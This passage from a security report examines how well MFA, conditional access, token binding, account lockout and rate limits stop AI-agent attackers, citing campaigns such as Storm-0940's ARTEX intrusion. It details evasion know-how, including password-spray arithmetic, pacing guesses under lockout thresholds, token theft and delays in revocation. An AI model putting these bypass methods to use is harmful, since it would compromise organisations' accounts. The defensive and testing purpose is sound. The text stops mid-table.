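An AI agent that has only a password fails at an MFA prompt, just as a human attacker would. It may guess or steal passwords faster than a person, but after each correct password it still needs a code, a tap or a signature that it cannot supply. If every login requires a passkey, trying more passwords does not help the agent.

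If the second proof is a code or a tap, the agent can try to get it from a person. Help Net Security reports Microsoft's view that AI lets attackers personalise every phishing message. It also lists four signs that used to give away people with faked identities: forged documents that looked wrong, clumsy writing, an accent in an interview and almost no trace online. Microsoft says that "AI fixes all four simultaneously". A better voice and a more convincing background could help an attacker as much in a call to a help desk as in a job interview.

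There is less evidence that AI has made phishing succeed more often. Infosecurity Magazine reports that generative AI probably contributed to the rise in phishing, but the yearly shares don't separate AI-written messages from human-written ones. They also don't show how many victims had MFA, or what kind.

Google's results suggest one way AI could weaken MFA. Doerfler and colleagues attribute targeted attackers' success partly to better tools and more time per victim. An AI agent can spend that time on thousands of people at once, at little extra cost. Ordinary phishing might then succeed about as often as targeted attacks did in 2018, when text messages stopped 76% of them and prompts 90%. Those figures come from 214 accounts, so they are only a rough guide to how far protection could fall.

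As far as Microsoft can tell, this has not happened on a large scale. *The CISO Cheat Sheet to Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2026* (Microsoft, 2026), a summary by a Microsoft employee, says that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions to a meaningful degree. A persuasive agent also needs a real person to respond before the code or prompt expires. However persuasive the agent is, the genuine site will reject a passkey signature made on a fake one. Against an organisation that uses only passkeys, the agent would have to talk someone into a reset, get them to approve its access on the genuine site, or find an account that doesn't use MFA.

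### Accounts with no person to ask

Accounts used by programs normally log in without MFA, because nobody is there to read a code or touch a sensor. Examples include a backup program that logs in to a service account at night and a website that contacts a payment company and sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the program making the request. The organisation could let the program calculate a one-time code itself, but it would have to store the code's secret key alongside the password, where a thief could take both. Help Net Security's summary of Microsoft's 2025 report identifies these accounts as a gap in organisations' MFA coverage.

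Attackers used this route before they had AI agents. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* lists several state-linked groups that misused service accounts or service principals (the identities applications use in Microsoft's cloud). An agent can do the same work faster, because searching files for keys and trying them is routine and doesn't require persuading anyone.

A campaign in autumn 2026 included both kinds of login. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents for testing security. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*, they tried passwords on 327 accounts at eight organisations from 10 to 14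 October. More than 151,000 logins failed, and Microsoft saw none succeed. These failures are little evidence about MFA, because account lockout affected almost 98% of the attempts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

The attackers got further with stolen credentials for applications from ConnectWise, which supplies IT management software. Its customers had already given these applications access to their Microsoft 365 systems, and the applications could log in without a user present. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents tried to enter more than 2,250 customer systems this way. The security firm Huntress found almost 1,000 systems with login activity from the attackers' address, and more than 300 where a login succeeded. It is unclear how the attackers stole the credentials, but once they had them, passkeys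 for every employee of the affected customers would not have stopped these logins.

A second case involved only application identities. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker that Microsoft calls Storm-3168 and the security firm Sysdig had earlier named JADEPUFFER. The attacker used two service principals to map a victim's cloud systems for about 15 hours and then attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes. Microsoft judged from the timing that these operations were automated. Deletion protection and resource locks, which prevent changes to protected files and services, blocked some of them. Microsoft recommends fewer long-lived secrets, narrower permissions for each application and closer monitoring of application logins.

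The credentials for one of the two identities had appeared in a public post on GitHub, although Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker found them there. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, a news round-up from November, reports that Microsoft says it has seen attackers use agents to search public code for exposed secrets and then use what they found against the organisations concerned.

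An attacker who gets past MFA once may not need to get past it again. Clubic's *Microsoft prévient et alerte* (2026) summarises a sequence that Microsoft's incident responders see repeatedly, in which the attacker tricks a person, finds credentials that belong to software, such as API keys, and uses them to gain higher privileges. Storm-2949 followed this pattern, using the accounts it had taken over to open a store of secrets and read dozens of them in four minutes. Microsoft believes these included the credentials for the organisation's main production application, which Storm-2949 had previously failed to enter.

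An AI agent that starts inside a network can also get around MFA at login, either by searching the machines it controls for keys that programs have stored or by taking over a session in which an employee has already passed MFA. A range that adds MFA prompts for its human accounts but leaves working keys in its files may therefore measure little more than how quickly the agent finds those keys.

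## Conditional access, device checks and token binding

An attacker who relays a password and code through a fake login page usually logs in from their own machine. Conditional access can refuse that machine even though the password and code are correct. In Microsoft's Entra ID, administrators write policies as if-then rules, for example "if someone opens the payroll system, require a company laptop". According to Microsoft's *What is Conditional Access?*, Entra applies these policies after the user completes the first login step, normally a password.

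### One login through a policy engine

A conditional access policy can depend on the user, the application, the network address, the device and risk. Microsoft's *Describe Conditional Access in Azure AD* defines an account's risk as the probability that someone has compromised it. Information about the device can come from Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, which marks a laptop or phone as compliant if it meets the organisation's rules, such as having an encrypted disk.

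Microsoft describes two phases. Entra first collects the details of the login, including the network location and the identity of the device. It then compares them with every policy that applies:

login allowed = no applicable policy blocks it, and the user meets the requirements of every applicable policy

If any policy blocks the login, evaluation stops. Otherwise, Entra prompts the user for whatever is missing, such as an MFA code. Once the user is logged in, further rules can restrict the session, for instance by preventing downloads of sensitive files or requiring a new login after some hours.

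Suppose a company requires MFA for all employees and also requires a compliant device for the payroll system. An accountant logs in from her company laptop. Later, an attacker tricks her into typing her password and a fresh code into a fake page, and relays both to the real login page from a rented server.

| | Company laptop | Rented server |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Correct | Correct |
| Authenticator code | Correct | Correct |
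| Device | Registered and compliant | Unknown to the company |
| Policy 1: MFA for everyone | Met | Met |
| Policy 2: compliant device for payroll | Met | Not met |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

More passwords and codes would not help the attacker, because the server would still not be a compliant device. But administrators can set a policy to require all of its conditions or only one. If the company had put MFA and the compliant device into a single policy and accepted either, the code would have been enough to let the attacker in.

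Some signals are easier to fake than others. A registered laptop can prove its identity with a cryptographic key, but the login software only reports its platform (such as Windows or macOS), and Microsoft warns that this information is unverified.

### Why a stolen token bypasses the login

After a user logs in, a website usually stores the session token in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request. Entra issues access tokens, which an app presents to a service such as email, and refresh tokens, which the app uses to get new access tokens.

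Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. The email service checks that Entra signed the token, that it has not expired and that it permits the request. It doesn't require a password, a code or a compliant laptop, because Entra checked those before issuing the token. A thief who copies the accountant's token to the rented server can therefore read her email from a machine that could not have logged in.

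Thieves can get tokens from fake pages that relay the whole login to the real site and keep the resulting token, or from malware on the user's device. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that malware with enough access can read the files and memory where a browser keeps its cookies, and concludes that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system. Thieves also sell stolen access to one another.

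### Tying the token to a device

Token binding makes a copied token useless on another machine. As with a passkey, the user's device creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, ideally in a security chip that does not let software export it. The service links the public key to the token or session. The device must then sign a proof with the private key for each request or when it renews the token.

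DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, requires a proof with every request. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, published it as RFC 9449, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. When an app uses an access token, it calculates

proof = Sign(private key; type of request, web address, time, unique number, hash of the token)

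The token contains a fingerprint of the public key. The service checks that the proof matches this fingerprint, the request and the token, and that the proof is recent. A thief who copies the token and one proof cannot use that proof for a different request. The service can also record each proof's unique number and reject any proof it has already seen.

Certificate-bound tokens, which RFC 8705 defined in 2020, use the encrypted connection instead. When the app connects, it proves that it holds the private key for its certificate, and the service compares that certificate with a fingerprint in the token. This method suits programs on company servers, which can manage certificates more easily than a person's browser. DPoP puts its proof in the web request, so the user does not need a certificate.

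Chrome's Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) protect website logins. Ackerman and colleagues explain that the site issues short-lived cookies and renews them only if Chrome proves that it still has the private key, so a stolen cookie works only until it expires. The rest of the site can keep using ordinary cookies, so developers only have to add a way to register keys and renew cookies.

Microsoft says that, with token protection on, Entra issues an access token to an app only if the app presents a sign-in token tied to a registered device. The access token itself is not tied to the device, so a thief who copies it can use it until it expires or the service rejects it.

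| Method | When the device proves it has the key | What a copied token can do elsewhere | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | With every request | Nothing, if the service checks the proof | Published standard; each app and service must support it |
| Certificate-bound tokens | When it connects | Nothing, if the service checks the certificate | Published standard; each app and service must support it |
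| DBSC | When Chrome renews a cookie | Works until the cookie expires | Chrome on Windows, on websites that support it |
| Entra token protection | When an app asks for an access token | A protected sign-in token fails; an access token still works | Desktop and mobile apps for some Microsoft services; browser support in preview |

The two products became much more widely available this year. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that DBSC was on by default for users of Google Workspace, its office suite, in Chrome on Windows. Google had also announced support for macOS. Entra's token protection left preview on iPhones, iPads and Macs in August, according to *Token Protection* (2026) by Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Token protection covers Exchange (email), SharePoint (files) and Teams, plus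 Microsoft's remote desktops on Windows. In browsers, it protects only some web apps that manage Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and only on Windows and Macs.

It is unclear how many services enforce either of the two open standards. Entra relies on Microsoft's own methods instead, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a white paper from the German security firm ERNW.

ERNW tested token protection and found that, as Microsoft promises, protected refresh tokens could not be reused to obtain access tokens. However, ERNW could still obtain unprotected tokens under Microsoft's recommended configuration, partly because that configuration doesn't cover web apps. ERNW advises organisations to add policies that block unknown platforms and require compliant devices.

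### Ending a session early

When an administrator disables a hacked account, Entra stops renewing its tokens, but a service that checks only the signature and expiry time of access tokens keeps accepting those already issued until they expire. This can take up to 90 minutes, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) on ERNW's Insinuator blog.

Microsoft tried issuing shorter-lived tokens but found that they made apps less reliable without removing the risk. It now uses continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra notifies services of events such as a disabled account, a changed password or a high estimated risk. The service then rejects the user's token before it expires and sends the app back to Entra, which rechecks the policies.

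Microsoft says a rejection can take up to 15 minutes. Insinuator measured the delay three times for each of eight kinds of event on four services, checking every ten seconds.

| Service or event | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| SharePoint and Teams, most events | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Microsoft Graph (the shared interface to Microsoft's cloud data) | A few seconds to several minutes |
| Exchange | Often up to 5 minutes |
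| High estimated risk, any service | Often 2 to 5 minutes |
| Use from outside the permitted network addresses, any service | None measured |

Three measurements give only a rough idea of the delay, but an automated attacker can do a lot in even five minutes. Storm-2949, the intruder who posed as IT support, read dozens of secrets in four minutes. Storm-3168 carried out about 150 cloud operations in 35 minutes, well within the 90-minute gap.

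The immediate response to a change of network address may help most against token theft. If a company allows access only from its own addresses, a supported service can reject a copied token as soon as the thief uses it from a rented server, even if nobody has noticed the theft. Microsoft says this requires a list of permitted addresses, because the services cannot enforce rules about countries in real time. Companies whose staff work from home or travel would have to route staff traffic through known addresses.

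Insinuator examined access tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33, or about 4.5%, supported early revocation. It found no sign of support in Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys for other programs. Even when a service supports this, the app must request a token that Entra can revoke early, and Microsoft's own apps often do not.

CAE can also make a token theft worse. Microsoft allows CAE tokens to last up to 28 hours because Entra can revoke them early. A thief who triggers none of the listed events can therefore use a stolen one for far longer than an ordinary token. Only 7 of the 33 services in Insinuator's sample issued these long-lived tokens. Administrators can shorten them to the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must log in again.

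### Exceptions and unsupported applications

Many policies exclude some accounts. Microsoft advises administrators to exclude emergency accounts from token protection so a mistake in the rules can't lock everyone out. Service accounts are a bigger gap. According to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), Microsoft recommends excluding all of them from conditional access because its controls do not work on them. Organisations can buy a separate licence to write policies for applications' own identities, but an attacker who finds a service account's password may face no device check.

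Unsupported apps create pressure for more exceptions. Microsoft's *Token Protection Deployment Guide* warns that Apple's Mail and Calendar apps lose access to protected services when an organisation enforces the policy. If a senior manager insists on using them, the easiest solution is to exempt the manager, whose mailbox is probably among those most worth protecting. Early revocation also doesn't work for guest users from other organisations.

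### Approval on one device, access on another

Device-code phishing tricks a user into completing a genuine login that gives an attacker's machine access, as happened to the victims of EvilTokens. It misuses a login method meant for devices without a convenient keyboard, in which the user approves the login on a second device. A device check helps only if it applies to the machine that receives the token, even if the user's own laptop is compliant.

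Few organisations need this login method, and ERNW recommends blocking it through conditional access. ConsentFix is a newer trick in which the victim sends the attacker a web address that contains proof of the approved login. ERNW has no equally good defence against ConsentFix, because the login method it exploits is too common to switch off.

Token binding can also help an attacker. If an attacker persuades a user to approve the registration of the attacker's device, Entra can issue a token bound to that device, and every proof the device signs will be valid. By default, ordinary users can register devices. Requiring devices to be compliant as well as registered makes this attack harder.

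### An agent on a compliant machine

None of these methods stops an agent that already controls a compliant laptop. The agent's requests come from the right device and often from a permitted network address. Even if it cannot copy the private key, it may be able to use the browser or app that has access to the key. It can also use any session the employee has open.

In 2022, CISA's red team controlled workstations that a device check would probably have accepted, but the MFA prompt still stopped the team. A new MFA request can therefore stop someone on a trusted device. Device checks are most useful against an outsider who has relayed a code.

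Token binding still restricts an agent inside the network. The agent can't send the session to a rented server and continue from there, or sell it to another group. It has to keep working through the compromised machine, where EDR may detect it and staff can cut off its access by disconnecting the machine.

On a cyber range, the effect of conditional access would depend on which machine the agent starts on. An agent that starts on an employee's compliant laptop might never fail a device check, while one that starts on an unregistered machine in the same network could fail every time.

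### Vendor claims and missing measurements

The evidence on how many break-ins these controls prevent still consists of vendors' claims. Ackerman and colleagues, who work for Chrome's developer, Google, report "a significant reduction in session theft" for sessions that DBSC protects, but they give no figure, comparison group or method for counting thefts. Microsoft says that its policies reduce attacks with stolen tokens, but it does not say by how much. In 2025 it described token theft as "relatively rare" without giving a rate. ERNW's independent tests are more informative, but they show how the controls respond in a lab, and real attackers may break in another way.

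Google or Microsoft could measure the effect of token binding by randomly choosing which accounts get it first. Investigators would then count confirmed takeovers in both groups without knowing which accounts had it. They would need to count takeovers of every kind, not just stolen cookies, because a thief who can't reuse a cookie might operate the victim's own browser instead.

If attackers took over 1 in 100,000 accounts during such a trial, each group would need about 4.7 million accounts for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Few organisations other than the big login providers have that many users.

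A test with an AI agent could be much smaller, because researchers can give the agent a stolen token in every run. The agent would need to run on an outside machine with a copied token and on the user's own laptop, with binding on and off in each case. MFA settings and token lifetimes would have to stay the same. If binding works as designed, it should greatly reduce the agent's success from the outside machine and have much less effect on the laptop.

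## Account lockout and limits on password guessing

Account lockout limits how many wrong passwords someone can try, while MFA and conditional access usually act after they enter the correct one. Lockout is one kind of login throttling, which also includes delays between attempts, temporary blocks on a network address, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easier for people than for programs).

### The lockout counter

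Active Directory has three lockout settings. The threshold is the number of failed logins that locks an account, and can be set from 1 to 999, or to 0 to turn lockout off (Microsoft, *Account lockout threshold*). The duration is how long the account stays locked, which can be from one minute to 99,999 minutes (about ten weeks), or until an administrator unlocks it (Microsoft, *Account lockout duration*). The observation window is the time that must pass after a failed login before the count of failures returns to zero. It cannot be longer than the duration, so the count is back at zero by the time the account unlocks automatically (Microsoft, *Reset account lockout counter after*).

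Suppose the threshold is ten and the other two settings are both 15 minutes. An employee who mistypes her password four times and then waits 15 minutes starts again from zero. An attacker who makes nine guesses in each 15-minute period never locks the account, so these settings limit the attacker to 9 × 96 = 864 guesses a day but don't limit the total.

Microsoft's *Set the account lockout threshold to recommended value* recommends a threshold of ten failed logins. The CIS benchmark for Windows 11, as reproduced in Tenable's *1.2.2 Ensure 'Account lockout threshold' is set to '5 or fewer...'*, allows at most five, and the US military's guide for Windows 10, in EventSentry's *Microsoft Windows 10*, allows three. Tenable lists the default as 0, which means accounts don't lock until an administrator sets a threshold.

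Entra's version, smart lockout, is always on. Microsoft sets the threshold at ten failures, or three for US government customers, and the first lockout lasts one minute. If the next login after a lockout fails, the account locks again, and repeated lockouts get longer. Microsoft keeps the rate of increase secret so that attackers cannot plan around it. Entering the same wrong password again doesn't add to the count, which helps people whose phone keeps submitting an old password.

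Two of Microsoft's pages give different accounts of how many guesses an attacker gets. The main page says that Entra synchronises lockouts across its data centres, so the total number of guesses should differ only slightly from the threshold. Microsoft's *Configure smart lockout thresholds*, a training page, says that each data centre counts guesses separately. If that were still true, an attacker who reached five data centres could make 50 guesses instead of ten.

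The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a much higher limit with a harsher consequence. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover logins to government systems. One chapter, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, allows no more than 100 consecutive failures on one account with one password or other proof of identity. The service must then disable that password, and the user has to set up a new one. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the number of people who would need help to get back in. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Passwords that people choose themselves are much easier to guess, and NIST lets agencies set lower limits.

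| | Active Directory | Entra smart lockout | NIST ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures allowed | 1 to 999, or no limit | 10 by default; 3 for US government customers | At most 100 in a row |
| What follows | A lockout of fixed length, or until an administrator ends it | A one-minute lockout at first, then longer ones | The service disables the password |
| What clears the count | The end of the observation window | A password reset, among other things | A successful login |
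| What the service counts | Failures per account | Failures per account, separately for familiar and unfamiliar locations | Failures per account and type of proof |

A successful login resets NIST's count of failed attempts. If the account's owner logs in every morning, an attacker could make up to 99 wrong guesses each day without reaching the limit.

### Spraying and how to spot it

An attacker who guesses many passwords for one account soon reaches the lockout threshold. Password spraying avoids this by spreading the guesses across accounts. If an attacker tries one password on 10,000 accounts, each account records only one failed login, the same as after a typing mistake. A Russian state group used password spraying to get into Microsoft's systems in late 2023.

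Defenders can find the pattern by counting failed logins across accounts. If all 10,000 guesses come from one network address, a count per address makes the attack obvious. If they come from 1,000 addresses, each address produces only ten failures, which might look like ordinary mistakes by staff in a small office. The defender then needs a count for the whole organisation, such as the number of different accounts with a failed login in the past hour, compared with a normal hour. A spray that lasts for weeks is harder to find because its failures are mixed in with those of ordinary users.

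An alert based on lockouts alone can miss a careful attacker. Elastic publishes a rule that searches the last 30 minutes of Entra logs for an excessive number of locked accounts. The rule should detect an attacker who repeatedly locks accounts, but a password spray that locks no accounts would not trigger it.

A system that detects password guessing must also block the attempts, since one of the guesses may be right. Microsoft says Entra analyses network traffic and unusual behaviour and blocks logins it classifies as malicious, even if the password is correct.

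### How many accounts a spray opens

The expected result of a spray depends on how many people choose the same passwords. Let p₁ be the share of accounts that use the commonest password, p₂ the share that use the second commonest, and so on. An attacker who can make k guesses per account does best with the k commonest passwords, which cover

λ(k) = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

of the accounts. Across N accounts, the attacker can expect

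correct passwords found = N × λ(k)

With 10,000 accounts and λ(k) = 0.1%, that comes to 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. An attacker often needs only one. If people choose their passwords independently, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − λ(k))^N

which is above 99.99% in this example. A company with 200 accounts and the same λ(k) would face an 18% chance. MFA may still stop the login after a correct guess.

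The best-known estimate of λ comes from *The science of guessing* (2012), in which Bonneau analysed the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users. Yahoo's system scrambled each password with a secret key that was destroyed before the analysis, so he could count how often each password occurred without learning what it was. He concluded that the passwords offered fewer than 10 bits of security against online guessing across many accounts. Ten bits correspond to a random choice among 1,024 passwords, and ten guesses would cover about 1% of those. The University of Cambridge also reported that 1% of the passwords could be guessed within ten attempts.

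At Entra's default threshold, an attacker would guess about 100 passwords correctly in an organisation of 10,000 if λ were 1%. A λ of 1% is probably too high for a company today, because Bonneau's data came from a consumer service and many employers now reject the most common passwords. The table shows how much the result depends on λ.

| λ(k) | 200 accounts: passwords found (chance of at least one) | 10,000 accounts: passwords found (chance of at least one) |
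|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 (2%) | 1 (63%) |
| 0.1% | 0.2 (18%) | 10 (over 99.99%) |
| 1% | 2 (87%) | 100 (over 99.99%) |

Using more machines does not change these numbers if the service counts failures per account, because all the machines share the same k guesses. More machines do help if the service counts failures per address and each machine has its own. With ten wrong guesses allowed per address, an attacker can try a password on ten accounts from one address, or on all 10,000 from 1,000 addresses. Addresses are easy to rent, so a per-address limit mainly stops attackers who don't rent more.

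Banning a list of passwords lowers λ. NIST requires such a list and says it should include common and previously leaked passwords. The list should be long enough to cover the passwords attackers are likely to try before they reach the guess limit, and NIST sees little benefit in making it much longer. If no remaining password were used on more than 1 in 100,000 accounts, ten guesses per account would succeed on at most 0.01% of accounts, a hundredth of the Yahoo figure.

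How close an organisation gets to that depends on what people choose instead. If everyone whose password is on the list adds the same digit to the end, the attacker can add that digit to their guesses. NIST therefore tells services to help users choose a strong replacement, and Entra lets administrators add their own banned words, such as the company's name.

### Credential stuffing

Credential stuffing doesn't depend on which passwords are popular, because each account gets one attempt with its owner's own leaked password. If L of the organisation's employees appear in the leak and a share r of those passwords also work at the organisation, the attacker can expect

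correct passwords found = L × r

This formula does not include the lockout threshold. If a leak covers 500 employees and r = 5% (both figures are invented), the attacker finds 25 correct passwords and the other 475 accounts each record one failure, so even a threshold of two would lock nobody out.

Password reuse is common enough to make this worthwhile. *A Measurement Study of Authentication Rate-Limiting Mechanisms of Modern Websites* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) cites one study in which 38% of users had the same password on different sites and another in which over 43% did. These figures are not estimates of r, because someone may reuse a password on two shopping sites but not at work, or may have changed it since the leak. MFA and a banned list that contains leaked passwords both help more than lockout.

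### How many websites limit guesses

Lu and colleagues tested how websites respond to repeated wrong passwords, using accounts they had created. They started with the 500 most popular sites in the United States and could test 182. On each site they tried up to 100 wrong passwords, with pauses of 8 seconds to about 17 minutes, and recorded when the site blocked them or showed a CAPTCHA.

With 8-second pauses, the researchers could make more than 100 login attempts on 63 sites. Longer pauses raised the number to 112, and another 19 sites allowed continued guessing after the researchers changed their network address or, in one case, deleted the browser's cookies. A patient attacker could therefore keep guessing on 131 of the 182 sites, or 72%. These sites allowed at least 84 guesses a day, and 63 of them allowed more than 10,800.

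Lu and colleagues also examined how attempts were counted on the 119 sites that reacted at the shortest pause. Switching accounts started a new count on 84 sites, and switching addresses did so on 39. At least four sites are in both groups, and these presumably count each combination of account and address separately.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of Website Login Policies*, Al Roomi and Li (2023) ran a simpler, automated test on about 18,000 sites. They entered 15 wrong passwords one second apart and then tried the correct one. They report that only about 25% to 30% of the sites limited logins, whereas in the 2018 results nearly 80 of 182 popular sites (about 44%) reacted within ten attempts. Smaller sites probably do less to protect logins. The sample also overrepresented poorly protected sites, because the program had to create accounts automatically and often failed at CAPTCHAs.

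Neither program could act like a determined person. *Towards Exploring Cross-Regional and Cross-Platform Differences in Login Throttling* (Cai, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 very large services by hand, ten of them Chinese. The researchers solved more than 300 CAPTCHAs, avoided IP addresses with a bad reputation, and tried each service's website and app.

Nine services allowed at least 25 wrong passwords on the website, the app or both. The five Chinese services among them also required a code sent by text message after the correct password. X blocked the testers after five failures but allowed five more from a new address. Microsoft's OneDrive displayed a lockout message after nine failures but still accepted the correct password. OneDrive is a consumer service, so this result doesn't show that Entra has the same weakness.

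*Will Any Password Do?* (2018), a test of 12 services, likewise found that large services combine several kinds of throttling, while smaller ones tend to lock the account. Counting failed guesses is therefore a poor way to compare sites unless the tester also checks whether the correct password works afterwards. A service may allow hundreds of guesses and still refuse the correct password from an unfamiliar device.

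These studies cover public websites, so their results are more relevant to web applications that organisations build or buy separately than to Entra logins, which have lockout by default. According to *Empirical Measurements of the Security, Privacy, and Usability of Website Password Authentication*, a Georgia Tech thesis, many websites don't limit guessing or ban common passwords, and poor settings often match the defaults of the site's software. If so, changing a few widely used defaults could protect many organisations.

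### Locking out the real user

Anyone who knows a username can lock the account by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. If ten wrong passwords lock an account for 15 minutes, an average of one every 90 seconds is enough to keep the owner out. A program can do this to thousands of accounts at once.

On many sites, an attacker can lock out an account's owner by repeatedly guessing wrong passwords. Lu and colleagues could not keep guessing on 51 sites, and 28 of these also refused the owner's correct password during a lockout. Cai and colleagues found the same risk on 7 of the 20 services they studied. They point out that someone could lock shoppers out during a sale, or keep people out of Zoom when they need to join a meeting.

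A lower threshold stops guessing sooner but makes it easier for attackers to lock users out deliberately. Margosis (2014), writing for the Microsoft team that recommends Windows settings, concluded in *Configuring Account Lockout* that no single setting suits every organisation. Most advice is to keep lockouts short. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces a NIST rule for government contractors, explains that lockouts are usually temporary because of the risk of deliberate lockouts, and lets organisations delay the next login instead of locking the account.

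Entra reduces the problem by counting failures from familiar and unfamiliar locations separately. Failures from one unfamiliar location can lock out others while the employee continues to log in from the office. An employee who is travelling may still have to reset their password. Where Entra passes passwords on to a company's own Active Directory, Microsoft recommends making the Active Directory lockout threshold two or three times higher than Entra's. Entra then locks first, and an attacker on the internet cannot lock employees out of the internal network.

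An AI agent could cause the same disruption by accident. If it tries too many passwords from inside the network, it may lock the account it needs, along with accounts that keep the business running. The lockout would end the attempt and alert the defenders, but the organisation would still have to deal with the outage.

### What an AI agent adds

An agent can send guesses faster than a person and from more IP addresses, but neither helps against a strict limit on guesses per account. Any large advantage therefore has to come from guessing more likely passwords.

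Personal data can make password guessing much more effective. Lu and colleagues describe an algorithm by Wang and colleagues that uses a person's details and their password from another site. It found the passwords of 73% of ordinary users and 32% of security-conscious users within 100 guesses. In another study they cite, knowing someone's expired passwords was enough to guess the current one for 17% of accounts within five attempts, too few to trigger most of the thresholds above.

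Both studies used passwords that had already leaked or expired, so no live login service was counting failed guesses. They also used specialised algorithms that predate today's AI agents. None of the work described here compares an AI agent with such an algorithm, and it is unclear whether an agent would guess any better from the same information.

An agent might be more useful for collecting the information. It could read thousands of social media profiles, or find an old onboarding document that explains how the company creates passwords for new staff. But Bonneau found that a list made for guessing a particular group's passwords was never more than twice as efficient as the best general list. His groups were broad, such as speakers of one language, so a list based on one company's habits might do better.

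The best-documented recent campaign shows no sign of clever guessing. The attackers who used the ARTEX agents averaged over 460 failed logins per account in five days, and lockout affected almost all of them. An agent that knew about the lockout threshold could have made far fewer attempts and attracted less attention, but one campaign is weak evidence of what other agents would do.

Agents inside a network may be able to avoid the counter by stealing password hashes, the scrambled versions that services normally store instead of the passwords themselves. A service can check a password against its hash but cannot easily recover the password from it. An attacker who has the hashes can test guesses on their own computer, where no login service counts failures, so lockout has no effect. Bonneau estimated that the Yahoo passwords had only about 20 bits of security against this kind of guessing,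 equivalent to a random choice among roughly a million passwords. Slow hashing methods, which NIST requires, make each guess take longer.

Password guessing also works differently in a small cyber range. If a range had 20 accounts with passwords as weak as those in the Yahoo data, there would be only an 18% chance that any of them used one of the ten most common passwords. Designers who need a guessable password on the attack path have to plant one, which makes success far more likely than in a real network of that size. A lockout threshold of ten would not make the test realistic if the planted password is the first one any attacker would try.

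## Rate limits on scanning and data collection

Password guessing takes many requests, and so do other parts of an intrusion. Searching a website for hidden pages can take thousands, as can copying a customer database one record at a time. Neither involves a wrong password, so neither triggers account lockout. A rate limit can still slow the attacker by capping how many requests a client can make in a given time, even if each request looks harmless.

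### Three ways to count requests

The simplest method is a fixed window. The service counts each client's requests, refuses any above the limit, and resets the count at the start of each minute. Arcjet's *Rate-limiting algorithms compared* notes that a fixed window can admit twice the limit around the boundary between two minutes. With a limit of 100 requests per minute, a client can send 100 in the last second of one minute and another 100 in the first second of the next.

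A sliding window looks at the last 60 seconds instead. Storing the time of every request would make this exact, but it takes a lot of memory and processing. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes a cheaper version used at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other people's websites. It keeps only two counts per client, for the current minute and the previous one. In his example, the cap is 50 and a client made 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The last 60 seconds include three-quarters of the previous minute, so the estimate is

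42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5

and the next request goes over the cap. The estimate assumes that the client spread its earlier requests evenly. Even so, when Cloudflare checked 400 million requests, the method had wrongly allowed or limited only 0.003% of them.

A token bucket allows short bursts. Each request uses up one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses requests until another token arrives. The table shows a bucket that holds five tokens and gains one per second.

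| Time | Tokens available | Requests | Accepted | Refused | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 second | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 5 (three more would not fit) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

This bucket admits at most 5 + 3,600 = 3,605 requests in one hour, so the burst allowance makes little difference to a long job. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses token buckets in its API Gateway, which handles requests from other programs. AWS warns that these limits are targets and that clients can sometimes exceed them.

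### What the cap applies to

A service can count requests per network address, account, API key or device. Apache APISIX's *API Gateway Rate Limiting* also lists caps for one part of a service and for all traffic together. A cap on all traffic protects the service from overload, but one heavy user can use up everyone else's share.

When a client reaches the cap, the service can delay further requests, return an error (usually 429, "Too Many Requests"), block the client for a while, or only alert staff. A delay or an error holds the attacker to the permitted rate, but a block can slow the attacker further. For example, if the cap is 100 requests a minute and exceeding it brings a ten-minute block, a client that repeatedly sends 100 requests at once and gets blocked averages about ten requests a minute, a tenth of the rate it could have sustained by staying within the cap.

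### How long a large job takes

For an attacker who stays just under the cap, the time needed is

T = R / (r × m)

where R is the number of requests the job needs, r is the number allowed per identity per minute, and m is the number of identities the attacker has. An identity is whatever the service counts by, such as an address or an account. A job of 1,000,000 requests at 100 a minute takes 10,000 minutes, or about 6.9 days, with one identity. With 50 it takes 200 minutes.

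| What the service counts by | One address, one account | 50 addresses, one account | 50 addresses, 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
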